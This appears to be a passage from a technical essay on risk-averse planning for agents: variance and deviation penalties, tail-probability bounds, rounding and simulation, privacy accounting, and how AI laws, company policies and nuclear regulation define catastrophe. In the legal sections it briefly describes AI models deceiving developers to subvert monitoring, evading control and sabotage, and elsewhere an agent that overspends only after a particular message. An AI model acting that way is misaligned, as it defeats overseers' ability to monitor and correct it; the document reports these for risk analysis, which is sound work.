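There is a second way to write the variance, which *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* uses to compare policies:

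V(s) = Σ p · ((k + m(s′) − m(s))² + V(s′)).

The term in the inner brackets is the surprise in one step, meaning how much the step changes the expected total. The variance is therefore an expected cost, where the cost of each step is its squared surprise. To find a policy with the smallest variance among those with the lowest expected cost, we first delete every action that raises the expected cost. All remaining policies have the same means, so the squared surprise of a step no longer depends on the policy, and a linear program can minimise the expected sum of these squares. This takes polynomial time, and a memoryless policy attains the minimum.

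The method requires the means to be the same under every remaining policy. If the agent may accept a higher expected cost to lower the variance, the surprises change with the policy, and the problem becomes hard.

### Choosing a policy under a variance limit

Mannor and Tsitsiklis study an agent that collects rewards over a fixed number of steps. Given numbers λ and v, they ask whether some policy has an expected total reward of at least λ and a variance of at most v. This problem is NP-hard because it includes the question of whether some policy has zero variance, meaning that it gives the same total on every run.

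The proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the run ends at once with a total of 0 with probability 1/2. Otherwise the agent goes through three states, choosing +3 or −3 in the first, +5 or −5 in the second, and +8 or −8 in the third. Half of all runs have a total of 0 whatever the agent does, so the variance is zero only if the other half also have a total of 0. The agent can achieve this with 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, which corresponds to the groups {3, 5} and {8}.

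With 3, 5 and 7, no choice of signs gives 0, because the numbers add up to 15, and whole numbers with an odd total cannot be split into two groups with equal sums. The closest is 3 + 5 − 7 = 1, which gives a variance of 1/4. An algorithm that could quickly decide whether zero variance is achievable would therefore also quickly solve every such splitting problem. The coin toss at the start is needed because without it any fixed choice of signs would give the same total every time, so the variance would always be zero.

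The example also works without negative costs. The agent could choose between costs of 0 and 6, 0 and 10, and 0 and 16, and the runs that end at once could cost 16. This adds 16 to every total and leaves the variance unchanged.

The problem is hard whether or not the policy may randomise, and whether it uses the running total or the whole history. It is strongly NP-hard for policies that use neither, by reduction from 3-SAT. The journal version of these results is *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes* (Tsitsiklis and Mannor, 2013).

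### Why the achievable pairs are not convex

For whole-number rewards, the pseudo-polynomial algorithm for zero variance works backwards from the last step, checking for each possible total reward whether the agent can guarantee it regardless of chance. A similar method that adds a linear program decides whether some policy has a mean of exactly λ and a variance of at most v.

The original question, with a mean of *at least* λ, is harder to handle because the set of achievable pairs of mean and variance is not convex. Suppose there are only two plans, one that always costs 0 and one that always costs 10. Each has zero variance, but a policy that tosses a coin between them has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so the point halfway between the two original pairs, with mean 5 and variance 0, is not achievable. In general, if a policy follows one plan with probability p and another with probability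 1 − p, its variance is the weighted average of the two plans' variances plus p(1 − p) times the squared difference of their means.

Linear programming needs convex sets, and a set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Mannor and Tsitsiklis get a convex set by replacing the variance with the expected square of the total. The two policies above have expected squares of 0 and 100, and the coin toss has 50, which is halfway between them. Pairs of mean and expected square therefore form a convex polygon. The algorithm divides the range of possible means into narrow intervals, uses linear programming to find the smallest expected square in each, and subtracts the square of the mean to get the variance.

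The algorithm approximates v\*(λ), the smallest variance that a policy with a mean of at least λ can have. It returns a number between v\*(λ − ν) − ε and v\*(λ + ν) + ε, for error margins ν and ε that the user chooses. Its running time is polynomial in 1/ν, 1/ε and the size of the rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis left open whether an exact pseudo-polynomial algorithm exists.

### A penalty on variance, and an algorithm from 2025

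Instead of limiting the variance, a designer can penalise it by maximising mean − λ · variance. The idea comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 to judge investments by the mean and variance of their returns. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* shows that deciding whether the best value reaches a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard in an MDP with loops, even if all rewards are non-negative. The proof again uses a coin toss that ends half the runs immediately, this time with a total of T. If the penalty is large enough, the best value reaches T only if some policy makes the total exactly T in all the other runs too.

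*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) gives an iterative algorithm for the penalised problem with a fixed number of steps. It starts with a guess y for the mean and measures the squared distance from y instead of from the true mean. For a fixed y, the penalty depends only on the final total, so ordinary backward computation finds the best policy if the state includes the running total. The algorithm then sets y to that policy's actual mean and repeats. No round makes the result worse, because a policy's average squared distance from any guess is at least its variance.

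Xia and Yu prove that the procedure stops after finitely many rounds at a local optimum, where small changes to the policy don't help. This optimum can be poor. For example, an agent might make a single choice between rewards of 0 and 10, with λ = 1. Starting from y = 0, the reward of 10 scores 10 − 10² = −90 and the reward of 0 scores 0, so the algorithm chooses 0 and stops. But always taking 10 has zero variance and a value of 10. Starting from any y above 4.5 would have led to this better policy, so it helps to try several starting points.

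The algorithm is guaranteed to find the global optimum under an extra condition, which multi-period portfolio selection satisfies. In the numerical experiments, it also found the global optimum for a queueing problem, but it found only local optima for an inventory problem.

Xia and Yu also describe a 2025 approach by Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz that treats the whole probability distribution over states as the state. This makes step-by-step optimisation work again, but Xia and Yu consider the approach computationally intractable because the space of distributions is continuous and high-dimensional.

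### Wasting money after good luck

Even if the computation were easy, a variance penalty could make an agent behave strangely. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that an agent that has received unexpectedly large rewards may seek losses later to bring its total back towards the mean.

Penalising the variance of total cost can make an agent waste money. Suppose the first step costs 1 or 3 dollars with equal probability, and the agent can then buy the same service for 1 or for 3 dollars. If it always pays 1, its total is 2 or 4, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. If it pays 3 after a cheap first step and 1 after an expensive one, the total is always 4 and the variance is zero. An agent that minimises mean + λ · variance with λ above 1 therefore pays two dollars more than it needs to whenever the first step is cheap. This doesn't reduce the probability of exceeding any budget, because always paying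 1 never leads to a higher total.

Once an agent has collected a large enough total reward, the waste becomes permanent. *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* proves that there is a computable total beyond which every optimal policy *minimises* its expected remaining reward. In its example, a run collects n units with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the agent can then take one guaranteed extra unit. With λ = 1, taking it every time gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, for a value of 2 − 2 = 0. Among rules that take the unit only below some fixed total, the best is to take it if the agent has fewer than two units, which gives a mean of 1.75 and a variance of about 1.19, for a value of about 0.56.

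In the version with costs, optimal policies also minimise the expected remaining cost once the accumulated cost passes such a point, so the waste happens only at lower totals.

### Mean absolute deviation

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, look for a penalty that doesn't discourage further rewards once a run is going well. The semi-variance, which counts only the runs below the mean, still discourages them, because extra reward on a good run raises the mean and leaves the poor runs further below it. For every size of penalty, they construct a model in which the optimal policy still minimises its later rewards.

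Another option is to penalise the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. The agent then maximises its expected total reward minus a penalty factor times this deviation. If the factor is at most 1/2, some optimal policy maximises its expected further reward once it has collected at least the highest expected total any policy can achieve. For any larger factor, there are models in which optimal policies minimise further reward after collecting a lot, as they do under a variance penalty.

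The mean absolute deviation is harder to compute than the variance. Deciding whether it reaches a threshold is PP-hard even in a Markov chain without loops, where computing the variance takes only a few linear equations. In the earlier example, four claims of 3, 5, 6 and 7 dollars are each paid or refused by the toss of a fair coin. The claims are independent, so the variance is a sum with one term per claim, (9 + 25 + 36 + 49)/4 = 29.75, and sixty claims would need only sixty terms. The mean absolute deviation is 4.5, but I know of no similar shortcut for computing it. It depends on which totals are above the mean of 10.5 and which are below, so the direct method goes through all 16 possible totals.

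The proof uses this dependence to recover tail probabilities. Let D(y) be the average distance of K from a number y. If we move y from 9 to 9.5, every total up to 9 becomes half a dollar more distant and every total from 10 upwards half a dollar less distant. The change in D is therefore half the difference between P(K ≤ 9) and P(K > 9), which means that

P(K > 9) = 1/2 + D(9) − D(9.5).

For the four claims, D(9) is 74/16 and D(9.5) is 73/16, so the probability of a total above 9 is 9/16, which matches the list of sums. Baier and colleagues modify the chain in two ways, giving it a mean of t in one version and t + 1/2 in the other. The mean absolute deviations of these two chains determine the probability of a total above t.

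They also study a penalty on the shortfall below a fixed threshold chosen by the designer. This penalty never discourages further rewards after a good run, and they can optimise it in pseudo-polynomial time. The counterpart for costs is the expected overspending, the average amount by which a run exceeds its budget. For whole-dollar costs, lowering the budget from B + 1 to B raises the expected overspending by exactly P(K > B), because each run whose total K is above B exceeds the lower budget by one dollar more. Computing the expected overspending exactly is therefore at least as hard as computing the tail probability, since subtracting its values at the two budgets gives that probability.

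## Rounding, inequalities and simulation when the exact tail is too costly

The hardness results apply to computing the tail probability exactly or deciding whether it exceeds a threshold. Safety requirements rarely need that much precision. A bank that limits its agent to a billion dollars probably wouldn't mind a limit of 990 million, and an upper bound on the probability of overspending is enough if the bound is low. Either approximation takes much less computation.

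### Rounding every cost up

Suppose a run has at most T steps, and we round each cost up to a multiple of some amount δ. This adds less than δ per step, so the rounded total K′ is at least K and less than K + Tδ. Whenever K exceeds the budget B, K′ does too, and whenever K′ exceeds B, K exceeds B − Tδ. Therefore

P(K > B) ≤ P(K′ > B) ≤ P(K > B − Tδ).

State augmentation computes the probability in the middle, with one level for each multiple of δ up to B. If δ = εB/T, there are only T/ε levels, however large the budget is. The computed probability is then between the probability of exceeding B and the probability of exceeding (1 − ε)B.

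We can check this on the four claims of 3, 5, 6 and 7 dollars, each paid or refused on a fair coin toss. Rounding up to multiples of δ = 2 gives costs of 4, 6, 6 and 8. Nine of the 16 subsets total more than 10 dollars, so the computed tail is 9/16, slightly above the true value of 8/16. Rounding down instead gives costs of 2, 4, 6 and 6 and a computed tail of 6/16, which is a lower bound.

The bank's agent has 1,000 states and a limit of one billion dollars. Suppose that its model has no loops and that no run takes more than 200 steps. For ε = 1%, we round costs up to multiples of 50,000 dollars, which gives 20,000 levels and about 2 × 10⁷ states. A table with one 8-byte number per state takes 160 megabytes, compared with 800 terabytes when we count in cents. A fee of 37 cents now counts as 50,000 dollars, but 200 such fees add up to 10 million dollars, or 1% of the limit.

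The inequalities hold for each run separately, so they also hold for the highest tail probability over all policies. A policy gains nothing from observing the exact amounts, which the rounded model leaves out. The part that rounding removes has no effect on what happens next, so the policy can use it only as a source of random numbers, and random choices don't raise the highest probability of reaching a bad state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis deal with this issue for rounded rewards.

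In a model without loops, T is less than the number of states, so the computation takes time polynomial in the length of the model and 1/ε. This is consistent with the PSPACE-hardness of the exact problem, because the error is in the budget. In the four-claims example, the probability of staying within budget rises from 7/16 to 8/16 when the budget goes from 9 to 10 dollars. Telling two neighbouring budgets apart requires ε below 1/B, which makes the number of levels larger than B again.

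### When rounding is too pessimistic

Rounding gives a poor answer if the total often lands just below the budget. Suppose an agent with a budget of one billion dollars always makes 199 payments of 5.01 million. It always spends 997 million, which is within the budget. But each payment rounds up to 5.05 million, so the rounded total is 1,005 million and the computed probability of overspending is 100%. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out that a safe policy can fail a rounded test in this way even when all probabilities are known. This problem is realistic for agents that have learned to use up their budgets. The remedy is to compute the lower bound as well and choose a smaller δ if the two bounds are far apart, though halving δ doubles the number of levels.

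McMahan and Zhu also have an approximate version of their method, which rounds costs down to multiples of εB/H, where B is the budget and H is the number of steps in a run. The policy it finds earns at least as much as the best exact policy, but because it rounds costs down, the policy may exceed the budget by up to εB. Running the method with a slightly smaller budget prevents this, but the reward may then fall sharply. For example, if the only profitable action costs exactly 10 dollars, an agent with a budget of 9.90 dollars earns nothing.

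*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) instead rounds the expected rewards. Its running time grows with the largest reward if the rounding levels are evenly spaced, but only with the logarithm of that reward if the levels differ by a fixed ratio, which also makes the error a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Both running-time bounds include the factor H⁷S⁵, where H is the number of steps and S is the number of states. For 200 steps and 1,000 states, this factor alone is about 10³¹, so polynomial time doesn't guarantee a usable algorithm here.

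### Runs without a fixed length

The rounding bound needs a limit T on the number of steps, and a model with loops may have none. We can choose a T, compute the rounded tail for the first T steps, and add the probability that the run lasts more than T steps. The maintenance agent from the section on bad states ends its run with probability 0.10 at every step, so the probability that it is still running after 132 steps is below one in a million.

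In other models, T must be very large. Suppose an agent must pass 20 tests in a row, each with probability one half, and has to start again after every failure. This model has about 20 states, but a run takes about two million steps on average. With 60 tests, the average is about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps. This exponential growth is why Haase and Kiefer's general formula for a sufficient budget divides by a probability raised to the power of the number of states.

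Rounding also doesn't help when many tiny costs make up the total. If the bank's agent pays one cent at a time, it can take 10¹¹ steps to reach a billion dollars. For ε = 1%, δ would then have to be a hundredth of a cent, so rounding would save no computation.

Discounting removes the problem of long runs because late costs add little to the total. Lu and Yi study agents that run forever, with costs between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ. For γ = 0.99, all costs after step 922 together add at most 0.01 to the discounted total. Lu and Yi subtract an allowance for these late costs from the budget, round the remaining budget down and round each cost up, so all three approximations err on the safe side. The guarantee still covers only discounted costs, so it does little to rule out large costs late in a run.

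### Upper bounds from averages

A second approach computes one or two averages and derives an upper bound on the tail from them, without tracking the running total. For example, suppose an agent with a budget of 5 takes 100 independent actions, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The probability of a total of 6 or more is 0.00053.

| Inequality | What it uses | Bound on P(K ≥ 6) |
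|---|---|---|
| Markov | the mean, 1 | 0.17 |
| Cantelli | the mean and the variance, 0.99 | 0.038 |
| Chernoff | the average of zᴷ for a well-chosen z | 0.0028 |

**Markov's inequality** bounds the probability of a total of at least 6 by the mean total divided by 6. When the mean is 1, at most one sixth of runs can reach 6, because a larger share would push the mean above 1. For a Markov chain, the usual linear equations give the mean. A linear program gives the highest mean over all policies, and dividing it by 6 gives a bound that covers every policy.

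Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that K is at least t above its mean μ by V/(V + t²), where V is the variance of K. Here t is 5 and V is 0.99, so the bound is 0.99/25.99, or about 0.038. The proof applies Markov's inequality to (K − μ + c)² and picks the constant c that gives the smallest bound. Computing the variance for a fixed policy also requires solving only linear equations. A bound that covers every policy is harder to compute, because the action that raises the variance most can depend on the total so far.

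**Chernoff's bound** applies Markov's inequality to zᴷ for some z above 1. When K ≥ 6, zᴷ ≥ z⁶, so the probability that K ≥ 6 is at most the average of zᴷ divided by z⁶. The bound is tighter because large totals count for much more in this average than in the mean of K. In the example, the average is (0.99 + 0.01z)¹⁰⁰, and z ≈ 6.3 gives the tightest bound.

For a Markov chain, let g(s) be the average of zᴷ for the costs that remain from state s. It is 1 at the end of the run, and elsewhere

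g(s) = Σ p · zᵏ · g(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, with their probabilities p and costs k. There is one unknown per state, whatever the budget. If costs are large, z has to be very close to 1, or zᵏ becomes too large to write down.

The equations also work for models with loops, as long as z is small enough. In the airport example, a passenger in the longer check has a 20% chance of another 5 minutes each time, so the average of zᴷ is finite only if 0.2z⁵ is below 1. The probability of a wait of 55 minutes or more is 0.0000064. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.375, Cantelli's gives 0.0036 and Chernoff's gives 0.00012. Chernoff's bound is 19 times too high, but an airport that only needs to show that the probability is below one in a thousand could use it.

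We can extend Chernoff's bound to every policy without tracking the running total, because costs already incurred multiply zᴷ by a constant, which doesn't change which action gives the largest average. We can therefore take the largest right-hand side in each state, as for bad states. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention exponential objectives as one of the few cases where the state doesn't need to include the total.

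This bound can be very loose. In Haase and Kiefer's three-state example with a budget of 5, the worst policy goes over budget with probability 75%, while the best choice of z gives a bound of 98%. The bound is much more useful when overspending requires many independent unlucky outcomes, as in the example with 100 actions.

### Simulating one policy

If the agent's policy is fixed, we can run it many times and count how often it overspends. The program only has to add up the costs of each run, so neither the number of states nor the number of digits in the budget makes this harder. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, compare the statistical methods for this. A common formula, due to Okamoto, gives the number of runs needed to estimate any probability to within an error e, with confidence 1 − α:

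N = ln(2/α) / (2e²).

For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures, needs at most 9,701.

By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the share of the 18,445 runs at or below each total is within 0.01 of the true probability for all totals simultaneously, again with 95% confidence. A shop can therefore use the same runs to estimate which budget would suffice for 95% of its shifts.

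Simulation doesn't solve the hard instances of the budget problem. If the probability differs from one half by only 10⁻¹⁸, the formula requires about 10³⁶ runs.

Bounding the probability of a rare catastrophe by simulation uses the same calculation as finding how many runs a tester needs to see a rare transition. About three million independent runs without a failure are enough to say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most one in a million per run. If one run fails, the total required rises to about 4.7 million. At one minute per run, three million runs take 50 hours on a thousand machines.

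Some of the usual software computes unreliable confidence intervals. The textbook interval uses a normal approximation, so if no failure occurs in the sample, it has zero width and puts the failure probability at exactly zero. Budde and colleagues tested the equivalent interval for expected costs on a chain where one run in a thousand is very expensive and all others cost nothing. With 500 runs, the 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time, which is roughly how often the sample includes an expensive run. Checking the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough also makes it unreliable, unless the method accounts for the repeated checks. Budde and colleagues examined ten tools that choose the number of runs for a given precision, and found only two whose default method for probabilities has a proven guarantee.

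### Simulation and the worst policy

A simulation needs a policy to choose the actions, and its result applies only to that policy. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues turned MDPs into Markov chains by choosing actions uniformly at random. This works for comparing statistical methods, but it would be a bad safety test. A refund agent that chooses at random between verifying and sending goodwill money pays out more than 100 dollars in 28% of shifts. The worst policy does so in 78.4%, and no number of simulated shifts with the random agent would reveal that.

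Testing more policies can raise the lower bound on the worst case, since the worst policy is at least as bad as the worst one tested. Testing gives an upper bound only if it covers every policy, which is impractical even for memoryless policies and more so for the far more numerous policies that use the running total. For example, an agent that overspends only after reading a particular message will not overspend in any test that leaves the message out.

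Lu and Yi sample transitions instead of simulating each policy separately. For each state and action, they draw several next states and consider all transition probabilities consistent with this sample. They include the rounded remaining budget in the state and compute the probability of overspending backwards from the last step, using the worst of these transition probabilities at every step. The resulting bounds hold at once for all the policies the method considers, including one selected after seeing the data. Ordinary simulation doesn't give this guarantee, because runs of one policy don't bound the probability that another overspends.

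The method requires a simulator that can start from any state, a known limit on how many next states an action can lead to, and a planner that finds the best policy among those that pass the test. Lu and Yi don't claim that such a planner runs in polynomial time. The sample size grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is how far the comparison policy stays below the allowed probability. If the allowed probability is one in a million, ρ can't be larger than that, so 1/ρ² is at least a trillion. For such rare events, it is more practical to measure or limit the probability of each dangerous step and compute the rest.

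### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy has the same computational problem, and people who work on it have used rounding for years. A differentially private analysis adds random noise to its results so that they reveal little about any one person in a database. Its privacy loss is at most ℓ (usually called epsilon) if adding or changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any set of results by at most e^ℓ. A weaker version lets the probability exceed this limit by a small slack, usually called delta.

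Each analysis of the same database reveals a little more, so the owner sets a privacy budget for all of them. Adding up the losses always gives a valid total, but it is usually much too high. For 100 analyses with a loss of at most 0.1 each, the sum is 10. If the owner accepts a slack of one in a million, a standard improved formula gives 6.3, and the optimal value is about 4.8.

Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, give the exact formula for analyses with different losses. When the individual analyses have no slack, the worst case is a simple kind of analysis that answers a secret yes-or-no question. It gives the true answer with probability eˡ/(1 + eˡ), which adds ℓ to the total loss, and otherwise the false one, which subtracts ℓ. If K is the total loss, the slack needed for a limit L is the average of

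max(0, 1 − e^(L − K)).

Outcomes within the limit have weight 0 in the slack, and outcomes above it have weights between 0 and 1. The slack is therefore never larger than the tail probability P(K > L).

100 analyses have only 101 possible totals when all their losses are equal, but can have 2¹⁰⁰ when the losses differ. Murtagh and Vadhan prove that the exact computation is #P-complete, even if the analyses have no slack of their own and their losses add up to a tiny number. #P is the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions, such as how many assignments make a formula true.

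Murtagh and Vadhan get around this by rounding each loss up to a multiple of a small unit and filling in a table by running total, much as in the rounding method for budgets. The reported total loss is never too low, and it exceeds the optimum for a slightly smaller slack by at most a margin the user chooses. The running time is polynomial in the number of analyses and the inverse of this margin. Murtagh and Vadhan built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish about a sensitive dataset.

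Later work computes such totals with the fast Fourier transform. The distribution of a sum of independent losses on a grid is the convolution of their distributions, which the transform computes quickly. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) cites two such papers by Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021. The second covers the noise commonly used when training neural networks on private data.

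Privacy accounting is easier than the budget problem for agents in one respect. Murtagh and Vadhan's result also covers an adversary who chooses each analysis after seeing the earlier results, provided that the list of loss limits is fixed in advance. Adapting doesn't help this adversary, so a single sum over outcomes covers every strategy. A refund agent, however, can choose between a payment of 20 dollars and one of up to 60 after seeing what it has already spent, so a bound for it must take the maximum over its choices at every step.

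## How laws and engineering standards define catastrophe

The calculations so far take the definition of catastrophe, the time period and the acceptable probability as given. For real systems, legislatures, regulators and companies choose them. The AI laws and company policies below define the harm in some detail but don't specify an acceptable probability. Two American rules for nuclear power and nuclear waste define the harm and also set a numerical limit on its probability. One defines the harm as reaching a bad state and the other as exceeding a cumulative total.

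### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of the most capable AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful activity of the federal government, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

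The law's threshold applies to an accumulated cost, but the total resets to zero with each incident. If Kᵢ is the damage from incident i and B is a billion dollars, the law counts a catastrophe when the largest Kᵢ exceeds B. A cumulative budget would count one when the sum of all the Kᵢ exceeds B. The sum is never smaller than its largest term, so a guarantee that the sum stays within B also covers each incident, but the reverse isn't true. For example, an agent that steals 2,000 dollars from each of a million people takes two billion dollars in all, but if each theft is its own incident, none comes near the threshold.

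The act doesn't define where one incident ends and the next begins, so a court might treat a million thefts by the same model in one weekend as a single incident. An incident can also consist of many steps, such as thousands of small transfers during one break-in. Computing the probability of exceeding the threshold would still require a running total within the incident, and including that total in the state, counted in cents up to a billion dollars, would make the state space much larger.

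The two thresholds are separate. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys 900 million dollars of property meets neither of them.

Other drafts treated accumulation differently. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included damage of at least 500 million dollars from a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set its threshold at 100 people or a billion dollars and didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite based on the California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier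 AI Developers* (2026). The amended law has California's threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars and requires the harm to come from a single incident.

The same numbers appear in a draft federal bill that Anthropic has been pitching to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk above this threshold. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of 900 million dollars in damage would fall below it.

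### What the companies count

OpenAI has two definitions, in separate documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy for the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the California law and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version effective July 8, 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" in what the company calls its plain meaning and leaves statutory thresholds to separate compliance documents.

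| Text | Harm threshold | Single incident? | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not required | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk |
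| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes, for these numbers | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No number; examples are existential threats and the destabilization of global systems | Not required | "Reliably low" |

OpenAI's own threshold is more than a hundred times higher in dollars than the one it uses for the law. The company says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. The threshold may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to a critical level of cyber capability.

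OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can count harm from more than one incident, but another of its criteria excludes some harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that no feasible measure can prevent or undo it. A loss that grows a little each week and could be stopped halfway doesn't meet this criterion, even if it eventually reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

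Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons that could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. For misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, it addresses sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". In terms of reachability probabilities, where x(s) is the probability of a global catastrophe starting from state s, the sabotage moves the world to a state where x(s) is much higher and no action can bring it back down. Such a state counts as bad because of what may follow, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

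### Capabilities and incidents that come before the harm

A stand-in state is one that a rule treats as the event to avoid or act on, even though the harm comes later or may never come. AI companies need stand-ins because much of the harm they worry about happens outside the AI's run. If an AI helps someone design a pathogen, the conversation may end months before anyone falls ill. A model of the agent's steps would have to include the person, the laboratory and the epidemic to reach the 50 deaths.

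OpenAI uses capability thresholds as stand-ins for severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if, given suitable tools, it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI requires each tracked risk to be measurable, meaning evaluations exist that closely track the potential for severe harm. It can run capability evaluations before release, when the model has not yet harmed anyone.

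On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards, which applies even if no harm of the size that OpenAI calls severe has occurred.

A capability can't be observed directly either, so it needs its own stand-in. OpenAI describes its routine evaluations as proxies for whether a model has reached a new risk tier. Some of them can help rule this out, but doing well on them doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold. The company therefore also uses expert testing and other evidence, and it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out. This errs on the side of caution about the capability, but the risk tiers don't specify how likely severe harm is once a model has it.

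SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law lets the companies choose these thresholds.

The laws do contain one stand-in for catastrophe. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and most of these involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one kind does not. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* defines it as a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. California has the same provision. A monitor that watches an agent while it runs might detect such deception, but it could hardly detect a billion dollars of damage before most of it had occurred.

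### Core damage in nuclear reactors

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for people living near nuclear power plants. The risk that a reactor accident kills an average person nearby soon afterwards should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. For cancer, the limit is 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

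To check these goals directly, an analyst has to model how the reactor fails, how radioactive material escapes, where the wind carries it, how fast people evacuate and what the radiation does to them. The NRC therefore also uses two simpler quantities. One is the core damage frequency, which is how many times per year a reactor's core is expected to lose its cooling water and heat up enough that severe fuel damage is likely. The benchmark is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or once in 10,000 years of operation. The other is the frequency of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected, with a benchmark of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

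Core damage frequency comes from a reachability calculation. The analyst lists the events that can start an accident, follows what happens when each safety system works or fails, and adds up the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage. In an example with invented numbers, a plant loses its outside power supply 0.03 times a year, its emergency generators then fail with probability 0.002, and the probability that nobody restores power in time is 0.1. This sequence adds 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year to the total. The analyst needs data on generators, pumps, valves and operators, but none on wind or evacuation, because the calculation stops at core damage.

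A small risk for one reactor adds up across many, as it does for agents. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, the probability of at least one core damage accident in 40 years would be about 33%.

The NRC also uses these numbers to judge changes to existing plants. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 normally accepts a change that raises the core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁶ per year. An increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ is normally acceptable only if the plant's total stays below 10⁻⁴, and a larger increase is normally not acceptable. A hundred changes of just under 10⁻⁶ each could still add almost 10⁻⁴, so the guide also asks for the cumulative effect of earlier changes. (These are guidelines for decisions. A plant doesn't automatically break the law by exceeding 10⁻⁴.)

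A stand-in state also lets a regulator learn from near misses. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid in one spot. Nobody received a harmful dose, and the core was intact. But the NRC estimated that the plant's condition had raised the probability of core damage over a year by about 6 × 10⁻³, which made the near miss one of the most serious in the agency's records.

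### When the link to harm is weak

The connection between a stand-in state and the harm can be written as

P(harm) = P(stand-in) · P(harm | stand-in) + P(harm without the stand-in).

A limit on the first factor protects people only if the other two terms are small. If a large early release at a nuclear plant happens at most 10⁻⁵ times a year, the plant meets the goal for prompt deaths if such a release kills an average person nearby with probability at most 5%, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

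The conditional probability varies widely between reactors. In the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, about half of the core melted, but the containment building held back most of the radioactive material, and the average dose to people in the area was about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. The Chernobyl reactor had no such building, and the explosion there in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Both accidents destroyed a core, so a regulator who looked only at core damage would count them as equal, and a designer judged only on core damage would have no reason to pay for a strong containment building. The second benchmark, on large early releases, addresses this.

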